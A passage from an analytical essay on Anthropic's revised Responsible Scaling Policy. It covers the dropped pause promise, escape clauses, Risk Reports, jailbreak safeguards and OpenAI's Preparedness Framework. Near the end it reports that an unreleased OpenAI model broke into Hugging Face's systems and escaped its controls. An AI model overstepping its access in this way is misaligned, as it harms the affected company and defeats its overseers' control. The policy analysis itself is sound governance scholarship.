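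GovAI finds the same incentive in the old policy and a second one in its escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. GovAI points out that a company wanting to use such a clause would have reason to argue that its model added little to the existing risk, even if it added a lot. So keeping both the promise and the exception would not have made the assessments honest.

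In a Risk Report, Anthropic only has to describe the level of risk. Karnofsky says this makes honesty easier, because the company no longer has to conclude that it has met a particular standard. Some findings still have consequences. If Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, it may need an outside review, and it has promised to delay in a few situations that depend on its competitors. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must explain what it has done to encourage regulation. These consequences are much milder than an open-ended pause, but admitting danger could still alarm customers, investors and regulators.

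The first evidence from the new system is mixed. According to Zinner, Anthropic based its announcement of 10 November 2026 about the automated research threshold on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. That is the kind of early admission Karnofsky hoped for. Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Nobody can say what Anthropic would have declared in either case under the old rule.

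Another, more basic objection is that any rule with serious consequences gives people a reason to deny that it applies to them. Carmakers have a reason to understate their emissions, and the usual answer is to have someone else measure them, not to abolish the limit. Anthropic could in principle have kept its pause promise and let an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

Karnofsky was reluctant to make outside review compulsory right away because Anthropic had almost no experience with it, and because the company would struggle to answer publicly a reviewer who judged it unreasonably on the basis of secret information. He also says impartial reviewers were hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might become major donors to them. These are serious practical problems, and they would be reasons to build up outside review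 before relying on it, as Anthropic says it is doing. But they don't show that companies must choose between a distorted assessment and no promise to pause.

### Goals that staff can reach

The third argument rests on Anthropic's experience with its own safeguards. Karnofsky considers the company's protection against jailbreaks a partial success, and he does not believe Anthropic would have achieved it without something very much like the RSP.

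The work needed much more than a good classifier. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve Claude to customers and keep them cheap and fast enough to run all the time. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who should get an exemption, and make sure partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer could get them to cooperate because the company had publicly committed to the goal.

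Anthropic also published a report in May 2025 on how its ASL-3 protections worked. Karnofsky says that when colleagues have since proposed changing a safeguard, someone has often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This discouraged changes that increased risk but did not forbid them. Anthropic says in its February announcement that it ran the protections at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons.

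It is less clear how much this improved safety. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. A critic who replied to his essay estimated that about ten hours of work would be enough to jailbreak almost any model, which would barely delay a person serious enough to build a biological weapon. The critic had spent only about five hours thinking about the question and admitted that the estimate might be wrong. The episode does show that a public goal can get a large company to do difficult safety work, but it leaves open whether that work stopped many capable attackers.

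The results on security were more mixed. Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. But staff disagreed about the target. Some thought that even skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company probably met even without the new limits. He also worries that the focus on weights distracted from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

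Karnofsky's example of failure is preparation for the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic had never defined it in detail, but people generally understood it to include protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had driven the earlier work disappeared. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of resources, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

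Anthropic supports this account with a report by RAND, which describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and says that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. But SL5 is one level above what Anthropic now recommends to the industry for novel weapons and automated research, and GovAI equates the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4. RAND's statement is therefore little evidence of whether Anthropic could have met its next security requirement. The evidence on that is mainly Karnofsky's judgement.

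He concludes from these cases that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time trying to beat his personal record than trying to beat the world record. Anthropic drew up its Roadmap on this principle, asking the people who would do the work whether they thought it was feasible.

One of the Roadmap's first goals, to match or outdo the bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks, has worked as intended. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 and called this a research problem on which progress was hard to predict. It then built an automated system, compared its findings with those from bounties held between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The goal was clearly achievable, but outsiders can't easily tell how ambitious it was, since Anthropic both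 chose the goal and graded the result.

A larger gap in the evidence is that Anthropic achieved its main success, the jailbreak protections, while the pause promise was still in force. Staff had a target they could reach, but their company had also said it would delay its models if they failed. Karnofsky believes most of the pressure came from the public goal. In his experience the old policy never made people sacrifice everything else for safety, and he expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to provide a strong incentive under the new one. He admits it is "very much an open question" whether the Roadmap will be as powerful.

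The argument also depends on Karnofsky's general view of risk. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", and he believes that many modest improvements can make a real difference. Someone who thinks disaster is almost certain without far stronger measures will see little value in goals that a company can comfortably reach. On that view, the old requirements were useful because the company could not have met them and would have had to stop. Karnofsky says outright that neither the old policy nor the new one could keep risk low on a voluntary basis.

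### What regulators should hear

The fourth argument is that the new policy gives lawmakers a more accurate picture. Karnofsky suggests they might decide that the recommendations are empty talk because the companies don't plan to follow them. Or they might decide that they can't leave safety to the companies and that the current laws, which mostly require transparency, are too weak. He thinks both conclusions are largely true and would have been true even if Anthropic had left its policy alone, so he sees little value in keeping up an impression that he considers false.

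Anthropic could have kept its old promise on paper instead of changing it. It had never properly defined the safeguards for ASL-4 and ASL-5, so it could have defined them loosely enough to comply easily, and most outsiders might not have noticed the difference. The company says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. Critics charge that Anthropic broke its promise, but they could easily see the change it made.

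A company's candour about what it will not do could still make regulation harder to pass. Karnofsky has noticed in policy discussions that lawmakers care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry down, and that they find it much easier to require what developers already do. If so, a safeguard that no company has adopted or plans to adopt is unlikely to become law. Anthropic may have made security against state attackers look less practical by moving it from its commitments to its recommendations.

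Karnofsky hopes that developers will adopt more and more measures that don't slow them down, so that governments can gradually make these compulsory. Meanwhile, the industry-wide recommendations would be ready if political support for strict regulation suddenly grew. He wants them to be something Anthropic could honestly tell a government to put in place and enforce.

GovAI argues that if only common rules can solve the problem, as Anthropic reasons, then Anthropic should be working harder to get them. In March 2026, GovAI acknowledged that the company was taking some steps and that the political climate was difficult, but it thought these efforts fell short of what the company's own reasoning called for. A frank statement that companies need regulation is valuable in itself, but it will do much more for safety if the company also argues for the regulation when legislators are considering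 an actual bill.

### Two separate decisions

Anthropic separated its industry recommendations from its company plan and dropped its promise to pause on the same day, but it could have done either without the other. It could have created the two columns and put the promise in the one for the company. Campos's 2023 proposal would have given governments their own document without releasing companies from any commitments. Google DeepMind keeps its safeguards in a single list but makes them depend partly on what others do.

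The collective action argument supports dropping the promise, or at least attaching conditions to it. It also explains why a company might recommend more than it will do alone. But dividing the policy doesn't solve the collective action problem, because rivals would gain just as much from a pause that Anthropic had promised in a separate company plan. It also doesn't fix distorted risk assessment, because staff will feel pressure not to admit a risk as long as doing so leads to a pause.

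The arguments about achievable goals and candour support separating a company's own safety plan from its recommendations for the industry. A company can give its staff a realistic list of projects and lawmakers a demanding list of safeguards, while still promising to stop if its models become dangerous before it is ready. Candour would require the company to drop that promise only if it did not intend to keep it.

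Karnofsky disagrees about the Roadmap. He says it was incompatible with the old policy because teams had to know whether to work on what was ambitious but achievable or on whatever would make the risk very low. This is a good objection if the company expects to need the stronger safeguards soon and has told its staff to prepare them. It has less force against a promise that serves only as a backstop, where staff would follow the Roadmap and the leadership would call a halt if a threshold was reached too early. He concedes that the conflict was smaller for the Risk Reports, but he again worries that the threat of a pause would distort their contents.

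He also considered preparing the new policy and holding it back until Anthropic had to use its escape clause. He does not think this would obviously have been wrong. But it would have left the company with two incompatible plans in the meantime, and he feared that other developers would learn that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He preferred to change the policy openly while nothing forced the company to.

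GovAI says that separating the commitments from the recommendations "makes sense". Its main concern was the loss of the pause promise, which it says makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and will go higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. GovAI still preferred an open change to a promise it had never expected Anthropic to keep.

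GovAI also thought that Anthropic could have put more into the company plan, such as minimum staffing or a minimum budget for the goals in its Roadmap, or a requirement that the board approve every model above a certain level of ability. Version 3.4 requires the board's approval only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Neither suggestion would force Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued, so the collective action argument is not a reason to refuse them.

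## The view that a developer should bind itself to what it recommends

Anthropic could have separated its recommendations from its own plan in February 2026 and still kept its promise to pause. Most critics object to the loss of that promise, not to the separation. But very few of them think a company should keep such a promise whatever happens. In the first of his two essays on version 3.0, Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to make a senseless pause just because it once said it would. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but he calls the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it. He still wants people to hold Anthropic accountable for breaking a promise.

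### People who relied on the promise

In a reply to Karnofsky's essay, Habryka gave the most detailed account of what Anthropic's staff had said about the RSP. He wrote that employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that it bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka had been asking about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push forward the state of the art, which he believed the company had broken. In almost every conversation, staff answered that the RSP, unlike any vague promises people might remember, was an explicit commitment, and that he should hold the company to it. Nobody told him that it applied only if other companies adopted similar policies.

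Another critic, who writes as aysja, called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and said people had made career decisions because of that promise. In aysja's view, readers expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then commitments, which many of them saw as the main reason to support the policy.

Habryka also thinks the promise influenced a much larger decision, about where people worried about AI put their effort. In 2023, they could have concentrated on asking governments to slow development directly. Instead, by his rough estimate, about 60 per cent of the field's talent and money went into testing models for dangerous abilities and writing commitments based on the tests. One participant objected that Habryka was overlooking a lot of technical research on misalignment, and a member of METR's staff denied that METR had drawn many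 experienced researchers away from such work. Karnofsky had seen even less political appetite for an immediate slowdown than for conditional rules, so he thought the record of those years counted more heavily against the campaign Habryka would have preferred.

Karnofsky replied to the reliance argument mainly by asking for details. He guessed there was some truth in it, but he was surprised by how little he had seen about who had promised what, and who had made important plans as a result. He could not recall coming across such a case, and the evidence he had seen was mostly a single quotation from Evan Hubinger.

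That quotation comes from an early argument about version 1.0. A critic had complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger, who had helped draft the policy, answered that the critic obviously had not read it, because the conditions were "very clear" and in bold type on the second page. In 2026 he said he had been defending the clarity of the conditions, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka found this evasive. He argued that the condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, since they could change the policy if they did not.

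Hubinger also pointed out that his plan had always depended on the policies turning into regulation, and regulation was indeed central to his argument in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He now considers that outcome extremely unlikely and agrees that people should put less faith in the plan. But a company that makes a promise as a first step towards a law can still be obliged to keep it in the meantime.

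The evidence that staff gave assurances is better than Karnofsky allows, since Habryka was describing his own conversations. There is less evidence that people acted on those assurances and were worse off as a result. One Anthropic employee had publicly listed a severe or wilful violation of the RSP among the things that would make him quit, which suggests the policy mattered to his career. But he did not think version 3.0 was such a violation. He considered it a better response to the situation than version 2, which he thought would not have led to good outcomes. Some people never relied on the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever given the policy the slightest credence.

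### What the old policy promised

Karnofsky also replies, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that the policy always had an escape clause. This describes version 2.2 well but overstates the escape clause in version 1.0, which was much narrower.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **When training stops** | A model is close to the next safety level and the security for that level is not ready | A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, and that security is not ready |
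| **Preparing for a pause** | Manage the company's plans and finances so that it can afford one | Run exercises for incidents and prepare internal stakeholders for possible pauses |
| **If rivals are less careful** | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments | Possibly lower the safeguards, while acknowledging the risk and pressing the US government to act |
| **Safeguards above ASL-3** | Define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models | Add more information about ASL-4 in a future update |
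| **Changing the policy** | The board approves changes after consulting the LTBT; most should be incremental | The board approves changes in consultation with the LTBT |

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote in bold that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safety procedures fell behind. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. In a footnote, Anthropic also rejected the reasoning it later adopted. It wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", and that it held this position to avoid a race to the bottom.

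Anthropic's September 2023 announcement, reposted as *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, warned that ASL-4 might require methods that were still unsolved research problems. It also said the policy implicitly required a temporary pause if the company could not keep up with the safety requirements. A reader in 2023 could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had foreseen a long delay and accepted it.

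Version 2.2 no longer included the promises to plan the company's finances around a pause and to define each safety level before reaching the one below it. Anthropic had dropped the second promise in March 2025 as an unnecessary complication, less than two months before it activated its ASL-3 protections. The broader escape clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic justified it by saying that the company itself would add little to the risk, which was close to the opposite of the footnote in version 1.0.

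The main text still made firm commitments, however. Anthropic promised to pause training if necessary, to withdraw a model it could not protect well enough and even to delete the model's weights, though it thought such steps would rarely be needed. It also wrote that the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning" and that it would advocate them for the whole industry. In May 2025, Anthropic was therefore binding itself to what it recommended to everyone else. It called the safeguards achievable although some belonged to ASL-4, a standard it had not yet defined. By then, Karnofsky had been arguing for a new policy for three months.

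Few people read a company's policy closely enough to find the footnote in version 2.2, and the employees who talked to Habryka did not mention it. GovAI concludes that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

### Whether Anthropic broke a commitment

People who disagree about whether a developer should bind itself to what it recommends often mean different things by "bind". An insurer that offers new terms from next year, as its contracts allow, is changing its policy. If a customer's house burns down and the insurer refuses to pay, it is breaking a commitment. When it tells customers that its brochure exaggerated their coverage, it is correcting a false impression.

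Anthropic's decision has elements of all three. The company followed its own amendment procedure and says it had not yet gone ahead with any model the old rules would have stopped, so in that sense it broke no rule. But an if-then commitment has value only if it still applies when the condition comes true, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Anyone who passed up other safeguards because of the commitment still lost something, like a customer who turned down other insurance and then had their policy cancelled at the first sign of fire.

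Karnofsky sees the change as normal for a new kind of policy. He says that other large projects of his changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to change only the details of this one. But Anthropic said in version 1.0 that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test. Karnofsky did not yet work there, so it was the company that gave readers that expectation, and aysja was entitled to rely on it, even if "most" left room for an exception.

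If Habryka's account is accurate, Anthropic also broke assurances that its staff had given him. Anthropic is to blame for the false impression it benefited from in the years before February 2026, not for correcting it. Mowshowitz accepts much of this. He thanks Anthropic for admitting the truth in advance and thinks that openly breaking a commitment shows more integrity than quietly breaking it later or changing the RSP just before a release. Admitting it early reduces the harm, because other people can revise their plans before a dangerous model exists, but it cannot undo the choices they have already made.

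Mowshowitz now wants Anthropic to stop using the word "committed" for anything it can later withdraw, and to say "intending" instead. An employee suggested "committed to under this policy", and a reader suggested calling it Anthropic's policy. The last seems the most accurate, since a published policy is harder to drop than an intention, but everyone knows that policies change. Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic can revise the RSP at any time, because this revision took him a year of hard work. The work required is a real obstacle, but outsiders could not see it, and it did not prevent the change they cared about most.

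### If the recommendations describe what safety takes

In his second essay, Mowshowitz judges version 3.0 as a new document. Anthropic presents its recommendations as what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low, so he concludes that anything less from Anthropic would be insufficient "by construction". He accepts that a company's plan can differ from its recommendations, but he expects Anthropic to try very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do. If it does not, at least while it is ahead, he agrees with the policy researcher Peter Wildeford that its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

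His conclusion is slightly too strong. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that a catastrophe will not happen. A developer without such an argument has failed to show that its model is safe, but this does not show that the model is dangerous. Before a model reaches a threshold, the developer may not fall short at all.

Even the weaker conclusion is uncomfortable for Anthropic. Karnofsky describes the recommendations as inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires drug companies to make the case that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. Under Anthropic's own plan, the company can release a model that it cannot show is safe, if it explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Mowshowitz complains that the policy never requires a model to pass a test before release. He adds that a company can always find an argument to convince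 itself if the release matters enough to it.

In his view, outsiders valued the old AI Safety Levels because they required Anthropic to do what it had promised even if this proved expensive, or at least to admit that it had not. Risk Reports preserve part of that benefit, since Anthropic must discuss in them whether it meets its own recommendations. But admitting that it falls short of a recommendation is much less embarrassing than admitting that it broke a promise.

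Anthropic largely accepts that its plan alone would not keep risk low, but it denies that this obliges it to stop. Whether this position is hypocritical depends on the kind of harm involved. Someone can campaign for higher taxes without hypocrisy while sending the government nothing extra, because one person's contribution would not pay for a hospital. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay instead compared Anthropic to a meat-eater preaching veganism, and thought it would have as much trouble persuading other developers. This case differs from the tax example because the meat-eater causes some of the harm he campaigns against.

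Like the collective action argument, the tax comparison fits misuse better than misalignment. If Anthropic's own model sabotages its work, other companies' carelessness does little to excuse Anthropic, so the consistency argument is strongest for misalignment.

### What rivals and governments can infer

Economists distinguish cheap talk from costly signals. Cheap talk requires no sacrifice and commits the speaker to nothing, so people say it whether or not they mean it. A costly signal requires a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would usually be unwilling to make. A company that didn't care about catastrophe could easily publish Anthropic's list of recommendations, but it would be far less likely to turn away customers for a year.

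Recommending a rule can cost a developer money even if it doesn't follow the rule itself, because the rule might become law and apply to the developer too. Suppose a security rule would cost a developer $1 billion, and the developer's support makes the rule 2 percentage points more likely to pass. Supporting it then costs the developer $20 million on average. This assumes the rule would not hurt its rivals more. If it would, the developer might support the rule for profit, and its support would be weak evidence of how worried it was.

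The next table uses more invented numbers to show how much a lawmaker could learn from watching what a company does. The lawmaker starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the company is seriously worried about catastrophe.

| Action | Worried companies that would do it | Unworried companies that would do it | Chance that the company is worried if it acts | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
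| Recommends a rule that has no prospect of becoming law | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Campaigns for a law that would burden it | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |
| Adopts a very costly safeguard alone | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Acting alone is the most convincing signal that a company is worried. But not acting alone is only weak evidence that it isn't, because most worried companies in this example wouldn't act alone either. Staying silent about a law is stronger evidence. The result depends heavily on the assumption in the last row that 20 per cent of worried companies would adopt the safeguard alone. If 70 per cent would, a company that didn't would lower the lawmaker's estimate to about 23 per cent. Much of the disagreement over Anthropic's sincerity is about how high this percentage is. Critics think a company that believed its own warnings would probably stop, while Karnofsky thinks even a very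 worried company would usually have good reasons to continue.

On his assumption, critics have a better case when they complain that Anthropic campaigns too little than when they complain that it won't pause. One reader thought the company should be shouting for help because competition was forcing it to give up things that were good for human survival. Another had always thought the point of Anthropic was to sound the alarm at about this stage, when its old commitments were starting to apply. A third was unhappy that Karnofsky spent only one sentence, two-thirds of the way through a long essay, admitting that "we can't leave this up to the companies". A defender answered that version 3.0 was a way of campaigning, since it set out for governments what the industry needed to do and encouraged outside review. The third reader replied that voluntary information gathering would not stop any company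 from training the next model.

Anthropic's change to its RSP also sent a signal to rivals. GovAI counted eleven other companies with similar frameworks, and says many had modelled theirs on the RSP. It worries that they will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, particularly on pausing, without adding anything like the Roadmap or the Risk Reports. One of Karnofsky's readers argued that if no company has to prove that risk is low before it releases a model, releasing models without proof becomes standard practice, and it will be harder for Anthropic to recommend anything stricter.

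Another reader questioned the idea of a "cautious" developer, since a company that drops its restraints to keep up with a reckless rival becomes less cautious. This weakens the argument for keeping that company at the front, which depends on it being much safer than the others.

Karnofsky hopes that rivals will copy version 3.0 of the RSP. He used to think that companies would compete to write the strictest policy and that these policies would improve their behaviour. Now he expects committed employees at some companies to do good work under a flexible policy, and other companies to feel pressure to match the work they can see. He concedes that a policy flexible enough to let a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing, and that the RSP would not force a company that copied it to write a good Roadmap. His hope therefore depends on rivals having employees who care about safety, or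 on outsiders looking closely enough to tell a serious Roadmap from an empty one.

### Who decides what is feasible

Anthropic concluded that keeping its old promise would have unacceptable consequences, and Anthropic itself would have suffered many of them. One commenter was astonished that people had written so much about the decision without mentioning money. The commenter wrote that Amodei was likely to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and that Karnofsky was too, through his marriage.

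Habryka argues that if even senior employees such as Hubinger misunderstood how binding the promise was, Anthropic benefited enormously from giving them that false impression. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders could not reasonably regard this as an accident, and it reminds him of the earlier belief that Anthropic would not push forward the abilities of AI. He held that belief himself, and he says the company knew people were making major decisions because of it but did not correct them. By his account, Anthropic gained goodwill from an expectation in both cases and later said it had never made the promise.

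Karnofsky's account of how the old promise distorted risk assessment gives the critics another argument. The critic aysja argues that if Anthropic could not trust itself to measure an ability honestly when the result might force it to pause, that too shows self-government has failed.

A financial interest does not make a judgement wrong. Karnofsky says he takes business costs into account because he thinks this will reduce more risk in the end, not because he values business goals for their own sake. GovAI and Habryka, who don't stand to gain from Anthropic's success, agree with part of his reasoning. GovAI thinks the collective action problem is real, and Habryka thinks the old RSP could not have worked.

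But Habryka's full claim is that the promise was unworkable "given what Anthropic is trying to do". Karnofsky similarly writes that the security needed to stop the best-resourced states seems incompatible in the near term "with being a high-velocity AI development company". Both are saying that Anthropic could not keep the promise and stay near the front of the race. Whether it should stay there is a separate question, and its leaders have an obvious interest in the answer. Mowshowitz expects them to keep going almost regardless of the risk, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that significantly hurts the company.

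## The view that a developer should commit if its rivals do

A developer can also make a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise that applies only if its rivals meet a stated condition. For example, it might promise to delay a dangerous model as long as every other leading developer does the same. This is less demanding than a promise to pause alone, because the developer does not have to fall behind. It is still more than a recommendation, because the developer has to act if its rivals meet the condition. One reader of Karnofsky's essay welcomed version 3.0 for this reason, and thought that promising to keep risk low regardless of rivals had never been the best choice, strategically or morally.

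The effect of a conditional commitment depends heavily on what the developer does when it cannot tell what its rivals are doing. Suppose two shops want to close on Sundays, but neither wants to lose customers to the other. Each could promise to close unless the other opens, or to close only once it has proof that the other will close. If neither knows the other's plans, both will close if they made the first promise and open if they made the second.

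METR and OpenAI wrote "unless" exceptions, as did Anthropic before February 2026. Anthropic now mostly promises to do more once it has evidence about its rivals. Google DeepMind says only that its adoption of its framework may depend on what others do, which could fit either approach.

### METR's escape clause

In its 2023 proposal, METR worried that scaling policies might slow down cautious developers while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. The problem was worst for the most extreme abilities, such as causing human extinction or automating AI research. METR thought that adequate safeguards for these might take a long and unpredictable time to develop, and that a policy might commit a developer to pausing indefinitely until they were ready.

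METR therefore suggested an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer could continue scaling if it believed the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits on scaling by all developers, including itself.

The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was "no longer safe". It would have to make clear that there were immediate catastrophic risks, not hypothetical ones, and that its own systems posed some of them. METR expected developers to work on their safeguards partly to avoid having to say this.

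This duty to confess is the most important part of METR's design, because it makes the exception unpleasant to use and gives governments a warning from the company that knows the model best. Karnofsky later suggested a much shorter clause, which a reader quoted beneath *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It would let a company stop following its commitments if a developer who did not follow them was "close to building more capable models than ours". Karnofsky referred readers to METR for more detailed language, but a company that copied only his sentence could use the exception without having to confess.

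Karnofsky now thinks METR's clause was partly a mistake. He and METR had imagined a single "risk line" that a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk on the public, but late enough that a campaign for global action could realistically succeed. In practice, Anthropic could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. A company in that position cannot honestly announce an immediate danger, so it cannot use METR's clause as written, even if its rivals are racing ahead.

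He would now tone down the wording about unacceptable and immediate risk. He expects that if a company invoked such a clause in the current political environment, nobody would be concerned or do anything. The wording is easy to fix, since a company in the grey zone could truthfully say "we can no longer show that this is safe". His expectation about the public reaction is a guess. Though it gives reason to doubt that the warning would work, it doesn't justify leaving the warning out.

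### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels of dangerous ability. A model with "High" ability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases such a model. A model with "Critical" ability creates a new kind of threat, so OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. In each of the three areas the framework tracks most closely (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself), OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at this level until it has specified good enough safeguards.

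OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective (presumably than its rival's).

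OpenAI's trigger is easier to check than METR's because it depends on a public release rather than a belief about other companies' scaling. A developer using METR's clause has to say that its own work is dangerous, while OpenAI has to conclude that lowering its safeguards would add almost nothing to the danger. Unlike METR's condition, OpenAI's limits the harm, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the condition. GovAI's objection to Anthropic's old escape clause applies here too, because a company that wants to use the exception has a reason to find that its own contribution to the danger is small.

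The condition is easier to meet in some areas than in others. If a rival releases a model that can break into well-defended computer systems, attackers can use that model, and OpenAI could plausibly argue that its own safeguards now prevent less harm. The condition is harder to meet for self-improvement. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical ability in this area is a model that lets it produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI worries that it would no longer be able to oversee its own systems, and a rival's careless release does not reduce that risk.

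The clause may not last. In a separate document about its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, that its work on safeguards had become more urgent for two reasons. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical ability in cybersecurity, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

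Both problems came from OpenAI's own models. The adjustment clause concerns competitors and doesn't help a developer whose own model has escaped its controls. No rival had released anything that would have let OpenAI invoke the clause, so OpenAI's Critical requirements applied in full if Astra met the threshold.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic lists its conditional promises in Appendix A of the RSP.

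| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead** | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
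| **Competitors have strong safety measures** | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk for its own highly capable models, and to delay as needed until it does |
| **General upleveling** | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily to delay |

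Anthropic's promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. They do not cover a model that crosses only the threshold for novel weapons. If every other developer secured such a model against state-backed thieves, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to catch up, but only if it could do so at a similar cost.

When Anthropic is in the lead, its promise lasts only as long as the lead does. Suppose its nearest rival is eight months behind and Anthropic needs a year to bring its security up to the standard it recommends. Anthropic would have to delay for at most eight months, and could then go ahead with the security work unfinished. That delay would still be a serious sacrifice for a company in a race. One commenter, who said they had no authority to speak for Anthropic, gave this scenario as an example of when the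 company might pause alone, and thought such a pause fairly unlikely but possible.

Anthropic's promise to delay does not cover the large gap between leading the field and having only careful competitors. Suppose five rivals are close behind it, four with excellent safeguards and one with poor ones. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, so the one careless rival is enough to release it from the promise. It will still maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, and in April 2026 it added that it might pause in cases the appendix does not cover. The critic aysja's complaint that Anthropic now promises only to be as safe as the least safe company is therefore too harsh.

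Aysja also objected that Anthropic had not publicly said it would pause if everyone else did. Appendix A comes close, but it commits Anthropic to matching its rivals' safeguards, not to pausing when they pause. Karnofsky writes that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative, but this is his own view and the RSP does not promise it.

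GovAI thinks the upleveling promise is valuable because it encourages companies to compete on safety, and urges other developers to copy it. Anthropic is much more likely to have to act on this promise than on the other two, because one rival with one better safeguard is enough to trigger it. If a competitor found a way to catch more jailbreaks with the same computing power, Anthropic would have to try to match it. But the condition about cost excludes the hardest cases, such as security against the most capable states. That security is expensive for every developer, which is why Anthropic wanted common rules for it.

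Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, not a serious attempt to solve a coordination problem, and says its benefits and drawbacks are both small. He did not want stronger promises because Anthropic can see little of what its rivals do, especially with models they use only internally. If it had promised to pause whenever it lacked evidence about its rivals, it might have to take a very costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea. He leaves open whether a future version will be stricter.

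### What a promise can do to a race

A conditional promise is useful only if it can change what somebody does. The next table shows a simple race in which two developers each choose whether to be careful or to race. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice.

| | The rival is careful | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer is careful** | 4 | 0 |
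| **The developer races** | 3 in one version, 5 in another | 2 |

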